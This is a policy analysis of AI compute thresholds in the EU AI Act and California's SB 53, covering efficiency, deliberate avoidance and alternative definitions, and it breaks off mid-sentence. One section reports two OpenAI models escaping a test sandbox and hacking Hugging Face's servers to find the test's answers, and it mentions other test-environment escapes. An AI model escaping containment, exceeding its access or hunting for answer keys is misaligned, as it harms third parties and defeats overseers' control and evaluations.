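Testing models with large inference budgets is the most useful proposal, because it measures the abilities that a determined user could obtain. It also isn't especially expensive. McFadyen and colleagues gave models five attempts at each of 71 short cybersecurity tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. That is at most 18 billion tokens per model, or about $90,000 at a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens. By comparison, training a model with 10^26 FLOP costs around $140 million at $2 per GPU-hour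 and 40% utilisation.

The tester has to decide when to stop, since a score that is still rising is only a lower bound on the model's capability. AISI is trying to define a minimum token budget by checking whether more tokens still let the model complete harder tasks, and to predict results at large budgets from runs with smaller ones. Ord points out that test results could bring a model under the law in the EU but not in California. The EU's Code of Practice already requires developers to take inference into account, but only for the most advanced models, so the requirement doesn't help identify capable models below the threshold.

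Another option is to regulate large deployments through the cloud companies that host them. Goemans and colleagues discuss identity checks for customers and automatic alerts for unusual patterns of use, but doubt that dangerous tasks would stand out. A hacking task of 50 million tokens on DeepSeek-V3 would occupy one H100 for less than a day, even at 5% utilisation, which supports their doubt. Ansari finds that 15 of 20 possible ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference already have a technical basis in commercial products. None is adequate against a government that wants to evade the rules, and they are much less effective when people run models on their own hardware. Rules for large deployments make more sense for harms that grow with the number of users, such as a fault that affects millions of people at once.

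Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also consider regulating the whole system instead of only the model. A system includes the main model and the tools, instructions and other models around it. For example, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, and it found a previously unknown software flaw. When another company builds a system that is much more capable than the underlying model, that company is in the best position to test it. Regulating systems would also cover teams of models, which a rule about single models would not.

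Most systems, such as customer service agents and language-learning apps, don't advance the frontier, and a regulator would have to find the few that do among a very large number. Critics also object that the strongest systems rely on frontier models, so regulating those models remains the most effective approach. Goemans and colleagues accept that the model still matters and want rules for systems in addition to rules for models. They suggest that model developers publish details of what they tested and under what conditions, so that a company building on the model can tell which combinations of tools and inference budgets have not been tested.

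## Which current models fall below the lines

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, however capable it is. Two of Anthropic's founders, chief science officer Jared Kaplan and chief architect Sam McCandlish, made the disclosure.

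### What Anthropic disclosed

McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, and that many of the 2026 models used considerably less than 10^26 operations. Kaplan said the same in the post that compares pretraining losses with capability scores. According to the summary of the post in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress and considers training compute insufficient to indicate what a model can do.

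Kaplan also predicted that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations, even if it placed no limits on the speed of its research. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource for that research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. This account follows 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post that describes the prediction in more detail.

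Anthropic did not give a total for any model or name the models on either side of the threshold. "Most" refers to the number of releases, so a small model counts as much as the company's largest one. The statement covers only released models, but Anthropic's chart of its losses includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the company already uses the strongest of them internally. SB 53 applies to a model from the time a developer trains it, so the compute for these three also matters legally.

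The counting method is nearly as uncertain. backslashN relays a clarification that the figure includes post-training, in which case reinforcement learning would not take these models over the threshold. But 机器之心 lists reinforcement learning and synthetic data among the things Anthropic needs compute for beyond the operations in a single training run. The two accounts are compatible if the list refers to research on reinforcement learning and the clarification refers to training the released models. Neither account makes clear whether Anthropic counted the compute used to generate synthetic data.

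Even if most of Anthropic's models are below the threshold, some are presumably above it, and one is enough to make the company a frontier developer in California. But its duties for individual models, such as transparency reports, apply only to those above the threshold. If Kaplan's prediction came true and none of the company's models passed 10^26 operations, the law would no longer cover any new ones. In Europe, models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations are still presumed to have systemic risk, and most of the Claude models in question are probably in that range.

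### What outsiders had estimated

Estimates from outside the companies had mostly been higher. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has put leading models at about 10^27 operations, which is less than the older trend would suggest. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023, and the compute for notable models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. If the largest runs had kept up that pace, they would have reached between 4 × 10^27 and 8 × 10^27 operations by the end of 2026.

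A run of 10^27 operations would be expensive but possible. At 40% utilisation, it would take 100,000 H100 chips almost ten months and, at $2 per GPU-hour, cost about $1.4 billion. Sacks's figure and Anthropic's statement can't both describe a typical frontier model, but they can both be right if a few of the largest models use 10^27 operations and most releases use far less.

Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN on the forum LessWrong, gives the most detailed outside estimates of the Claude models. Nesov infers a model's size from the economics of running it. A model with more active parameters costs more per token, so assumptions about the company's profit margin and about how efficiently its chips run point to a likely size. The next step is to assume a ratio, r, of training tokens to active parameters. Since D = rN, the usual formula becomes:

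$$C \approx 6ND = 6rN^2$$

Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models have about 650 billion active parameters and were trained on 120 tokens per parameter, which gives 3.0 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the guesses to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which reduces the total to 7.3 × 10^25, below the American threshold.

Because the parameter count is squared, cutting it by 31% halves the result, and halving the ratio of tokens to parameters halves it again. The hardware doesn't help to decide between the two estimates, because both imply a normal training time for a large model. Nesov's first version has 50,000 H100s running in 8-bit format, and the revised one has 25,000 in 16-bit format. At 40% utilisation, both runs take a little under three months.

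The revised estimate shows that Anthropic's statement is plausible, because ordinary assumptions about price, hardware and data can put a leading model of early 2026 below 10^26 operations. It is not independent support for the statement, since Nesov changed the assumptions to fit it.

Nesov thinks the Opus models up to 4.8 are probably below the threshold, and that Opus 5 may be too. The Mythos and Fable models, Anthropic's largest, could still be above it, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. 机器之心 interprets the disclosure more broadly, as evidence that the company's record-setting main models are below the threshold. Anthropic's wording is consistent with both interpretations. Mythos Preview, three versions of Fable and Opus 5.5 all came out in 2026, so if all five are above 10^26, at least six other Claude releases must be below it, and these could easily be Anthropic's smaller models.

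The range is even wider for OpenAI and Google. Both companies had passed 10^25 operations in 2023, and their current flagships are unlikely to have used less. It is not known whether those flagships used more than 10^26. Since December, the companies' large budgets have no longer seemed a good reason to assume so, because Anthropic also has a large budget and trained most of its models with less than that.

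Open-weight models are much easier to place above or below the lines because their developers publish the number of active parameters and often the number of training tokens. The table combines calculations based on these numbers with Nesov's guesses. Only the Llama figure is based on two methods with detailed public data.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | EU threshold, 10^25 | American threshold, 10^26 | Main uncertainty |
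|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | Below | Below | Leaves out attention and post-training |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | Probably above | Below | Attention and post-training probably take it past 10^25 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.0–6.2 × 10^25 | Probably above | Below | Utilisation of the chips; probably near the low end |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8–4.4 × 10^25 | Above | Below | Little |
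| Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | No figure | Unclear | Probably below | Judged only from their size relative to Opus and Fable |
| Claude Opus 4 series, up to 4.8 | About 7 × 10^25 | Probably above | Probably below | Nesov's guess, adjusted to fit the disclosure |
| Claude Opus 5 | No figure | Probably above | Possibly below | May be an early version of Opus 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No figure | Probably above | Possibly above | No public data on size or training tokens |
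| Claude Mythos and Fable models | Perhaps 3 × 10^26 | Above | Probably above | Nesov's working assumption for Fable 5 |
| OpenAI's and Google's current flagships | No figure | Almost certainly above | Unclear | Their developers' budgets allow either |

The strongest models are the hardest to place relative to the American threshold of 10^26. If compute estimates were too low by a factor of two, an Opus model estimated at 7 × 10^25 would cross the threshold, but DeepSeek's models would still fall below it.

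Nesov also suspects that some Claude models did not come from separate pretraining runs. Fable 5.2 may be Fable 5 with more pretraining, and Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5 by distillation. If so, their compute totals depend on the rules for cumulative compute. All of Fable 5's training would count towards Fable 5.2, but the training of Mythos 5 would probably not count towards Opus 4.8 in either California or Europe.

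### The Hugging Face incident

The threshold also affects which incidents a law covers. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the test's answers.

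On 18 November, California's Government Operations Agency published a report on the state's safety laws, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. By McCandlish's account, the report found that the 10^26 threshold left this incident out of scope. That would be an official example of the problem Anthropic's disclosure raises. The finding also suits Anthropic, which has asked for a threshold of 10^25 since June. The Governor of California's announcement of the report, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments but does not mention the threshold.

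If the compute threshold is the reason, both OpenAI models, one already public and the other unreleased, would have to be at or below 10^26 operations. That would put OpenAI in much the same position as Anthropic. Alternatively, the agency may not have been able to establish the models' compute.

OpenAI might not have had to report the incident under SB 53 even if both models had been far above 10^26 operations. The California Assembly summarises the law as requiring reports of incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, but the briefing mentions no injuries and no damage on that scale. Going by the Assembly's summary, a lower compute threshold might bring the models under the law without making this kind of incident reportable.

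The agency's proposals are broader than the current law. They include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. The Governor of California does not specify whether a compute threshold would limit any of these.

### How fast a fixed threshold loses ground

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in design, data or training method that lets a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. Mixture-of-experts designs are one example. Researchers often express such progress as growth in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for the efficiency of the method. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a level of ability that takes C₀ operations today will take, after t years:

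$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the gain at about sixfold a year. The time it takes for the required compute to fall tenfold is then:

$$t = \frac{\log 10}{\log 6} \approx 1.29\ \text{years}$$

An ability that takes 10^26 operations in December 2026 would take 10^25 about 15 months later, around March 2028. Under the older estimate, in which efficiency doubles every nine months, the same drop would take 30 months. The table shows both rates for a model that took 10^26 operations in December 2026.

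| Date | Compute for the same ability, doubling every nine months | Compute for the same ability, sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| December 2028 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| December 2029 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The two rates give modestly different results after one year and very different results after three. California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025. By December 2026, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^26 operations at the time of signing would have fallen to 3.4 × 10^25 at the slower rate and 1.2 × 10^25 at the faster one. A developer could therefore have trained a model as strong as those the legislature had in mind with well under half the threshold's compute, without trying to avoid the law.

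No single rate holds for every developer and every size of model. Many improvements help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture of experts cuts the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 at 10^20 operations but by a factor of 4 at 10^25. The Ant Group's experiments with sparse models also suggest that savings grow with scale. A rate measured on small models may therefore be too low for models near the legal thresholds. A rate from the frontier may be too high for a developer trying to reach the same ability with a hundredth of the compute. For that reason, the last figure in the table, 4.6 × 10^23, is probably too low.

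The compute a company needs also depends on which methods it knows. DeepSeek publishes technical reports that other companies can learn from, but Anthropic and OpenAI keep much of their work secret. A company that doesn't know the best methods needs more compute than the table indicates, so the leading laboratories may reach the same ability with far less than 10^26 operations while others still need that much.

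The sixfold estimate also predates 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster. Measured capability did not speed up as much, according to Radar Digital, and part of the fall in loss could come from larger runs instead of better methods. Nesov guesses that the methods that became available in 2026 reduce the pretraining compute needed by about a factor of three. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, an equally strong model trained with these methods would take 10^26, which is the American threshold.

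Beyond state law, some proposed international agreements would have governments monitor every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN thinks the disclosure is bad for such plans, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could become able to train these models sooner than the drafters assumed. Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. By Nesov's figures, a developer would still need at least 10^26 operations to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, though, the lower figure of 10^25 would be enough to match Fable 5 by early 2028.

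### More models above the thresholds

Larger training runs, by contrast, bring more models above the thresholds. If a developer's largest run grows four- to fivefold a year, it takes 17 to 20 months to go from 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, to 10^26, the American one. A company at the EU threshold in December 2026 would cross the American one between May and August 2028. A company that now trains models the size of V4-Flash would pass the EU threshold in about a year. Projections that assume this growth therefore show the number of covered models rising quickly by 2028, as companies well behind the frontier also cross each threshold.

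So far, such projections look more accurate for the European threshold than for the American one. Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models were about to pass 10^25, which fits the estimates for V4-Pro and Mistral Large 4, both close to or just above that threshold. But V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, which came out more than a year earlier, so DeepSeek's training compute has grown more slowly than the trend.

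Anthropic says that most of its releases are below the 10^26 threshold, although a projection from the old trend would have put nearly all of its important 2026 models above it. This undermines the assumption behind many estimates that a frontier developer must be training with about as much compute as the trend predicts, but one company's statement can't show how many models worldwide have passed 10^26.

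The trend could also resume. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Nesov expects that run, now due in January 2027, to take around 1.5 × 10^27 operations. This is only a guess, and a quarter of what Nesov expected earlier, but it would be 15 times the American threshold. A developer can use a more efficient method to train the same model for less money or a better model for the same money, and a company competing for the lead has good reason to train the better model. Kaplan's prediction is about what will become possible, so it doesn't conflict with Nesov's.

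The number of covered models also depends on what counts as one model. If Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 all come from one pretraining run, the European lifecycle rule would treat them as a single model, even though a list of releases would count them as three.

Growth in compute and algorithmic progress cause different errors, so one doesn't cancel out the other. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in December 2026 and increases its compute by a factor of 4.5 a year. By December 2028 its newest model takes 2 × 10^26 operations, and the American laws cover it even if it is well behind the frontier. Another company trains a model with 2.8 × 10^24 operations in December 2028. At the sixfold rate, this model is as capable as one that took 10^26 operations two years earlier, but it is below the American threshold and, unless the Commission designates it, outside the European rules for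 systemic risk. Raising the thresholds would exempt the first company's model but leave even more models like the second uncovered, while lowering them enough to cover the second would also cover many more models like the first.

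## Staying below a threshold on purpose

A model can be below a compute threshold, or appear to be, because of efficiency, avoidance or concealment. Efficiency here means compute savings that the developer would have made without any law. Avoidance means lawful design choices that the threshold influenced, such as a smaller training run. Concealment means a false or missing declaration. Tax lawyers draw a similar line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion.

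### Evidence of motive

Developers use an efficient method even when no threshold is near, and mixture-of-experts designs clearly fit this pattern. The Ant Group's sparse and dense test models were both trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations, so the researchers had no legal reason to prefer either.

A developer that avoids the threshold on purpose should leave different evidence from one that is merely efficient. It might stop a run just short of the threshold although it has the chips, data and money to continue, or its planning documents might compare designs by their legal status. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 operations, a developer that had been avoiding the law would shrink some of its runs or stop trying to avoid it, while a merely efficient one would carry on as before. Concealment would show up, if at all, as a mismatch between the declared compute and the hardware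 or billing records.

A compute count just below a threshold is, by itself, weak evidence that a developer stayed below it on purpose. The formula 6ND puts DeepSeek's V4-Pro just below the EU threshold, but the model's full count is probably above it, and DeepSeek published the figures that let outsiders work this out. A company trying to stay below would have left a larger margin.

There seems to be no public evidence that any developer has designed a model to stay below a compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos present their loopholes as potential and illustrate them with an imaginary developer. They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warned in 2024 that the EU threshold would encourage providers to optimise models to fall below it without necessarily making them less dangerous.

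Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market are a clear case of avoidance in AI hardware. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 reached exactly that rate. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, essentially the same chip limited to 400 gigabytes a second. ItHad similarly adapted the H100 to make the H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3. A year later, the US government replaced the data rate in its test with measures of processing performance, which brought both the A800 and the H800 under the restrictions.

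Nvidia had much more at stake than a model developer has. It needed a licence to sell chips above the limit in a very large market, whereas a developer whose model passes 10^26 operations can still sell it but has to write reports.

### Ball's argument and the replies

Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, argued that thresholds encourage avoidance in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Many laws regulate companies more heavily as they grow, as the Dodd-Frank Act does for American banks. Such rules distort behaviour, but the distortion is limited because companies generally want to grow. Compute, by contrast, is a cost that developers already want to reduce, so a threshold gives them a second reason to use less of it.

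Ball expected pressure to use compute more efficiently at both ends of the industry. Start-ups, universities and Chinese companies under export controls have little compute, while the largest companies can save millions of dollars from a small improvement in efficiency.

The article's examples are less convincing than its argument. One is a model from the Canadian company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters, but this compares parameters rather than training compute, and GPT-4 may have been a mixture of experts. Another is a rumour that OpenAI had shrunk the versions of GPT-4 it served to customers by 80–90%, which concerns the cost of running a model rather than training it. Ball's general point about efficiency has still held up well, as Anthropic's disclosure shows.

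Avoidance is also harder to prove when a developer has both legal and budgetary reasons to use less compute, because the decision alone doesn't show which reason mattered.

In a second article in Hyperdimensional, Ball raised the worry that developers could hide a large training run by spreading it over many data centres. Ball was not very worried about OpenAI or other leading companies doing this, but asked what would happen if some other actor did. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of thresholds published later in 2024 on the AI news site Transformer, replied that a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and also lie to the government about it, with a good chance of eventually getting caught. Spreading a run out doesn't reduce the compute that legally counts, so a developer that relied on it would still be breaking the law.

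Transformer's reply is convincing about hiding a whole training run, but less so about slightly understating a figure, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. It also doesn't address lawful avoidance, which involves no lying.

### Whether avoidance pays

The usual answer on lawful avoidance is that frontier companies gain more from a better model than they save in compliance. This depends on how far above the threshold the company wants to go. Suppose the value of a model rises with the logarithm of its training compute, and the developer would otherwise choose the run that maximises value minus compute cost. If it cuts that run to the threshold, it loses:

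$$\text{Loss} = K\,(x\ln x - x + 1)$$

K is the compute cost of a run exactly at the threshold, and x is the size of the run the developer wanted, as a multiple of the threshold. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, K is about $140 million for the American threshold and $14 million for the European one.

| Preferred run, relative to the threshold | Loss from cutting to 10^26 | Loss from cutting to 10^25 |
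|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | $0.7 million | $0.07 million |
| 1.5 times | $15 million | $1.5 million |
| 3 times | $181 million | $18 million |
| 10 times | $2.0 billion | $196 million |

A developer loses very little by training slightly less than it would prefer, because the last operations were barely worth their cost. If compliance costs $5 million, a developer comes out ahead by shrinking any run of up to 1.28 times the American threshold, or nearly twice the European one, to get below it. A company that wants to train with 10^27 operations wouldn't shrink its run that far. The formula is rough, and competition for first place could make a small shortfall more expensive than it implies. But it suggests that Ball is right about developers near a threshold and that the usual answer is right about those well above it.

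A company that already has one covered model also gains less by keeping another below 10^26, because it mainly avoids the transparency report and risk assessments for that second model. A model between 10^25 and 10^26 is still subject to the European duties if the company sells it in Europe.

Leading companies' requests don't suggest that they are desperate to escape regulation. Anthropic wants California to lower its threshold to 10^25, which would probably cover more of its own models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. These requests are only modest evidence, because they are easy to make and stricter rules can hurt smaller competitors more.

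The incentive would grow if the duties became heavier. The Governor of California's November 2026 proposals include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A company would spend far more to avoid a limit on its research than to avoid filing a report. If such powers applied only above a compute threshold, the sums in the table would no longer reliably predict which companies would stay below it.

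### Bunching in other fields

Economists have measured avoidance of size limits by looking for bunching, an excess of firms just below the limit. They estimate how many firms there would be at each size without the rule, usually by fitting a smooth curve to sizes further away, and add up the difference:

$$B = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{window}} (n_j - \hat{n}_j)$$

Here n is the actual number of firms of size j, and n̂ is the number the curve predicts. A gap just above the limit supports the same conclusion.

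French labour law is the best-known case. Many duties, including extra forms of employee representation, start at 50 employees, and France has far more firms with 49 employees than a smooth distribution would predict. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) fitted a model to data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. In the model, better managers run larger firms, and the rules raise the cost of labour from 50 employees upwards. They estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour and reduced GDP by 3.4%, or by 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

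Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, interpreted the same break differently. They assumed that a firm pays a one-off cost when it first reaches 50 employees, plus a continuing payroll tax. Their model fit the data best with a one-off cost of about one average employee's yearly salary and a tax of only 0.04%. Bunching therefore shows that firms respond to a limit, but estimates of the limit's economic cost depend heavily on the economic model used. Even a small cost can produce a visible pile-up, because a firm near the limit gives up little by staying just under it, as does an AI developer that shrinks a training run slightly.

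Some of the French bunching may also come from how firms report their headcounts. In 2010, Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier of the French statistics office found a much sharper break at 50 employees in firms' tax returns than in payroll records. The two sources count employees somewhat differently, so this doesn't prove that firms lied. But a researcher with only the tax data would have overestimated how many firms had really stayed small.

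The Dodd-Frank Act, Ball's own example, also produced bunching. It imposed extra rules on banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and more above $50 billion. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) used the distortion in bank sizes around these limits to estimate what the rules cost. The estimated cost was substantial, but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. The bunching supports Ball in one respect, since even companies that want to grow will hold back at a limit. The gap between the estimates is a reason to discount what AI companies say about the burden of compliance.

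A French firm can stay at 49 employees for years, but an AI developer whose largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year would pass through the range from 1 to 1.28 times the American threshold in two months. Bunching is therefore more likely among developers that grow slowly or make many mid-sized models. Avoidance could also do more harm in AI. A firm with 49 employees really is smaller than one with 60, but a developer that uses a better method to stay below a compute threshold may still have a model just as capable as one above it.

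Bunching of AI models just below a 10^26 threshold would be very hard to see. Suppose outsiders had compute estimates for 40 models between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About four would fall between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 by chance. If avoidance doubled that number, errors of a factor of 1.4 in either direction would scatter the four extra models over a range that already held about twelve, a count that varies by three or four through chance alone. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that there was no agreed standard for measuring training compute, so the estimates might count different things. The lack of visible bunching therefore doesn't show that nobody is avoiding the threshold.

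### What limits avoidance in Europe

The European Commission's strongest tool is its power under Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act to designate a capable model as having systemic risk even if its training compute was below 10^25 FLOP. This power is much more useful than a ban on avoidance would be, because the Commission doesn't have to show why the developer used so little compute. The power applies equally to efficient models and to models deliberately kept small.

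One criterion in Annex XIII, the Act's list of criteria for these decisions, is unrelated to training. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU's internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A popular model can therefore attract attention even if nobody knows its compute. But designation comes late and takes effort, because somebody has to notice the model, gather evidence and defend a decision that the provider can ask the Commission to reassess after six months.

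Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks if a model meets the threshold, and failing to do so is an infringement. If a provider doesn't notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative. It can also demand information and fine a provider that gives misleading answers. For a company with €10 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum fine of 3% is €300 million, which is a serious deterrent to concealment.

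Using a subsidiary doesn't help much in Europe. The Act's definition of a provider includes a company that has a model developed for it and then places it on the market under its own name.

The AI Act's coverage of unreleased models is weaker. The Act excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, and Recital 97 leaves out some purely internal uses. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so it is unclear whether those duties apply to a powerful model that a company uses only internally.

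Article 87 applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who report breaches they learned about through their work, including contractors and job applicants. It would cover an engineer who reported a declared count they knew was false. It helps less with lawful avoidance, although it also covers practices that defeat the purpose of the rules.

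### What SB 53 lacks

California has no power like the Commission's, and the legislature dropped the closest equivalents from its bill. According to a September 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis, the final amendments excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covered.

SB 53 also doesn't require developers to tell the state how much compute they used. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as relying on frontier companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, and on government bodies to verify what the companies say. The state therefore has little to verify when a company decides that it isn't covered. A developer could conceal a frontier model in California just by staying silent, whereas in Europe it would have to ignore a duty to notify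 and perhaps answer questions falsely.

The penalty is also small. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, scaled to severity, which is less than 1% of the compute cost of a training run at the threshold. Fines for several violations could add up, and reputational damage or an investor lawsuit could cost a company far more, but the fine alone would not support Transformer's argument.

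The definitions reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* mention affiliates only in the test for large developers, which adds up the revenue of a whole corporate group. None of the definitions adds up the group's compute. If two sister companies each did part of a model's training, the state would have to rely on the disputed cumulative reading of "frontier developer" to count their compute together, or persuade a court to treat them as one company.

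SB 53 regulates unreleased models more strictly than the European law does. Its coverage starts with training, not release, and large frontier developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company therefore can't avoid these duties by keeping its best model private. But the duties apply only above the compute threshold, so the law doesn't require developers to tell the state about a strong unreleased model below it.

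Whistleblower protections also may not cover an employee who reveals that a company shrank a training run to stay below the threshold. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that the act protects certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe they have information about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process and brief directors and officers on it at least quarterly. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final text protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that may not include the engineers who plan training runs. California's general labour law protects any employee who reports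 a suspected violation, which helps when a company conceals a run that crossed the threshold, but shrinking a run to stay below it is not a violation.

### Which choices leave the most room

The table compares how the laws treat each training choice. The savings figures are the measured or published estimates from earlier sections, and most come from models much smaller than those near the thresholds.

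| Choice | How much it can help | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | About sevenfold saving at 10^22 operations | Skipped work doesn't count | Skipped work doesn't count |
| More inference | About a tenfold saving on some tasks | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Distillation | 2.5-fold in an old study; large gains in some skills | Teacher's passes count unless the text is public | Teacher's passes unclear; its training probably doesn't count |
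| Reinforcement learning | Large gains from little compute, at least at first | Counts in full | Counts in full |
| Further training of another company's model | Depends on the original model | Modifier usually not a provider below one-third | Modifier's own compute may be all that counts |

Sparse designs and greater use of compute at inference give developers the most room to stay below the threshold under every law. They also look least like deliberate avoidance, because developers have strong commercial reasons for both. Europe can respond by designating the resulting model, but the American states can't, so these choices are more valuable to developers there.

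Distillation gives a developer with a large teacher model more room to stay below the threshold in America than in Europe. The European count includes the teacher's passes, which made up about 80% of the total in the worked example of a 32-billion-parameter student. The European exemption for public text removes much of that difference, though a company that published its synthetic data only to use the exemption would fairly clearly be avoiding the threshold. The treatment of further training is most uncertain in California, where the narrow reading could leave no developer responsible for a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

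In South Korea, how a developer can avoid coverage depends on whether a system must meet every criterion in the safety notice. If it must, the developer only has to keep the system from meeting one of them, and lowering the compute may not be the easiest way to do that.

### An anti-avoidance clause

Tax law has long dealt with arrangements that follow a rule's wording but defeat its purpose. Where the American economic substance doctrine applies, a transaction counts for tax purposes only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from its tax effects and the taxpayer has a substantial non-tax purpose for it. Britain's general anti-abuse rule is narrower. It covers an arrangement only if gaining a tax advantage is a main purpose and nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action.

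Some laws with size thresholds have clauses against deliberate avoidance. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids large platforms from splitting up their services to get around its quantitative thresholds. American merger rules disregard any arrangement that companies make to avoid their duty to notify the government. The AI Act and SB 53 have no such clause for training compute.

A clause modelled on tax law would treat a model as covered if its developer arranged the training to stay below the threshold and had no other substantial reason for the arrangement. It would almost never apply to a mixture of experts, a distilled model or a shorter training run, because each saves money. It could apply to a training run that a company divided among its subsidiaries for no technical reason. The clause would therefore address artificial arrangements but not the larger gap, which is that efficient models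 below the threshold are not covered.

Such a clause would also make the law less predictable. California wants definitions that are simple and that developers can apply before training, and a test of purpose would meet neither criterion. Tax authorities reduce the same problem by ruling on some arrangements in advance, but the state would need technical staff to do that for training runs.

An early draft of SB 1047, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, would have covered models trained with enough compute that a developer could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The developer's motive for staying below 10^26 operations would not have mattered, so the draft could have covered efficient models too. But developers would have had to predict benchmark results before training, and Transformer calls this kind of clause a fudge, though sometimes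 a necessary one.

An aggregation rule would be easier to apply. California could count all the compute that a developer, its affiliates and anyone acting on their behalf used to train a model, and hold the company that controls the training responsible for it. SB 53 already adds up revenue across a corporate group. The state would have to prove who controlled the training, which company records usually show, but not why anyone had divided it.

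## Other ways to draw the line

The California Department of Technology reviews the definition of a frontier model each year, and the statute lists points it must consider. Three of them can be used to test any new definition: whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply, how complicated this is to determine, and whether anyone other than the developer can check the answer. The department only has to consider these points, so it could support a definition that does badly on one of them. If Congress passes a federal definition, the department must also follow it as far as the purposes of California's act allow. Federal proposals could therefore affect California's definition even if Congress leaves the state laws in force.

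The list omits training methods, which are the main weakness of the present definition. A sensible fourth test is whether a definition treats equally capable models alike when they were trained by different methods. The present threshold of 10^26 operations fails this test.

*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article, lists several alternatives to compute, including benchmark results, revenue, number of users, how a model is used and parameter count. User numbers and uses describe what happens after release, so neither can cover a model that a company keeps for itself. Parameter counts fail the fourth test when one developer uses a mixture of experts and another doesn't. The other proposals need closer examination.

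### A lower compute line with a size filter

Anthropic (2026) proposed a two-part test in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which it published in June and wrote mainly for the US federal government:

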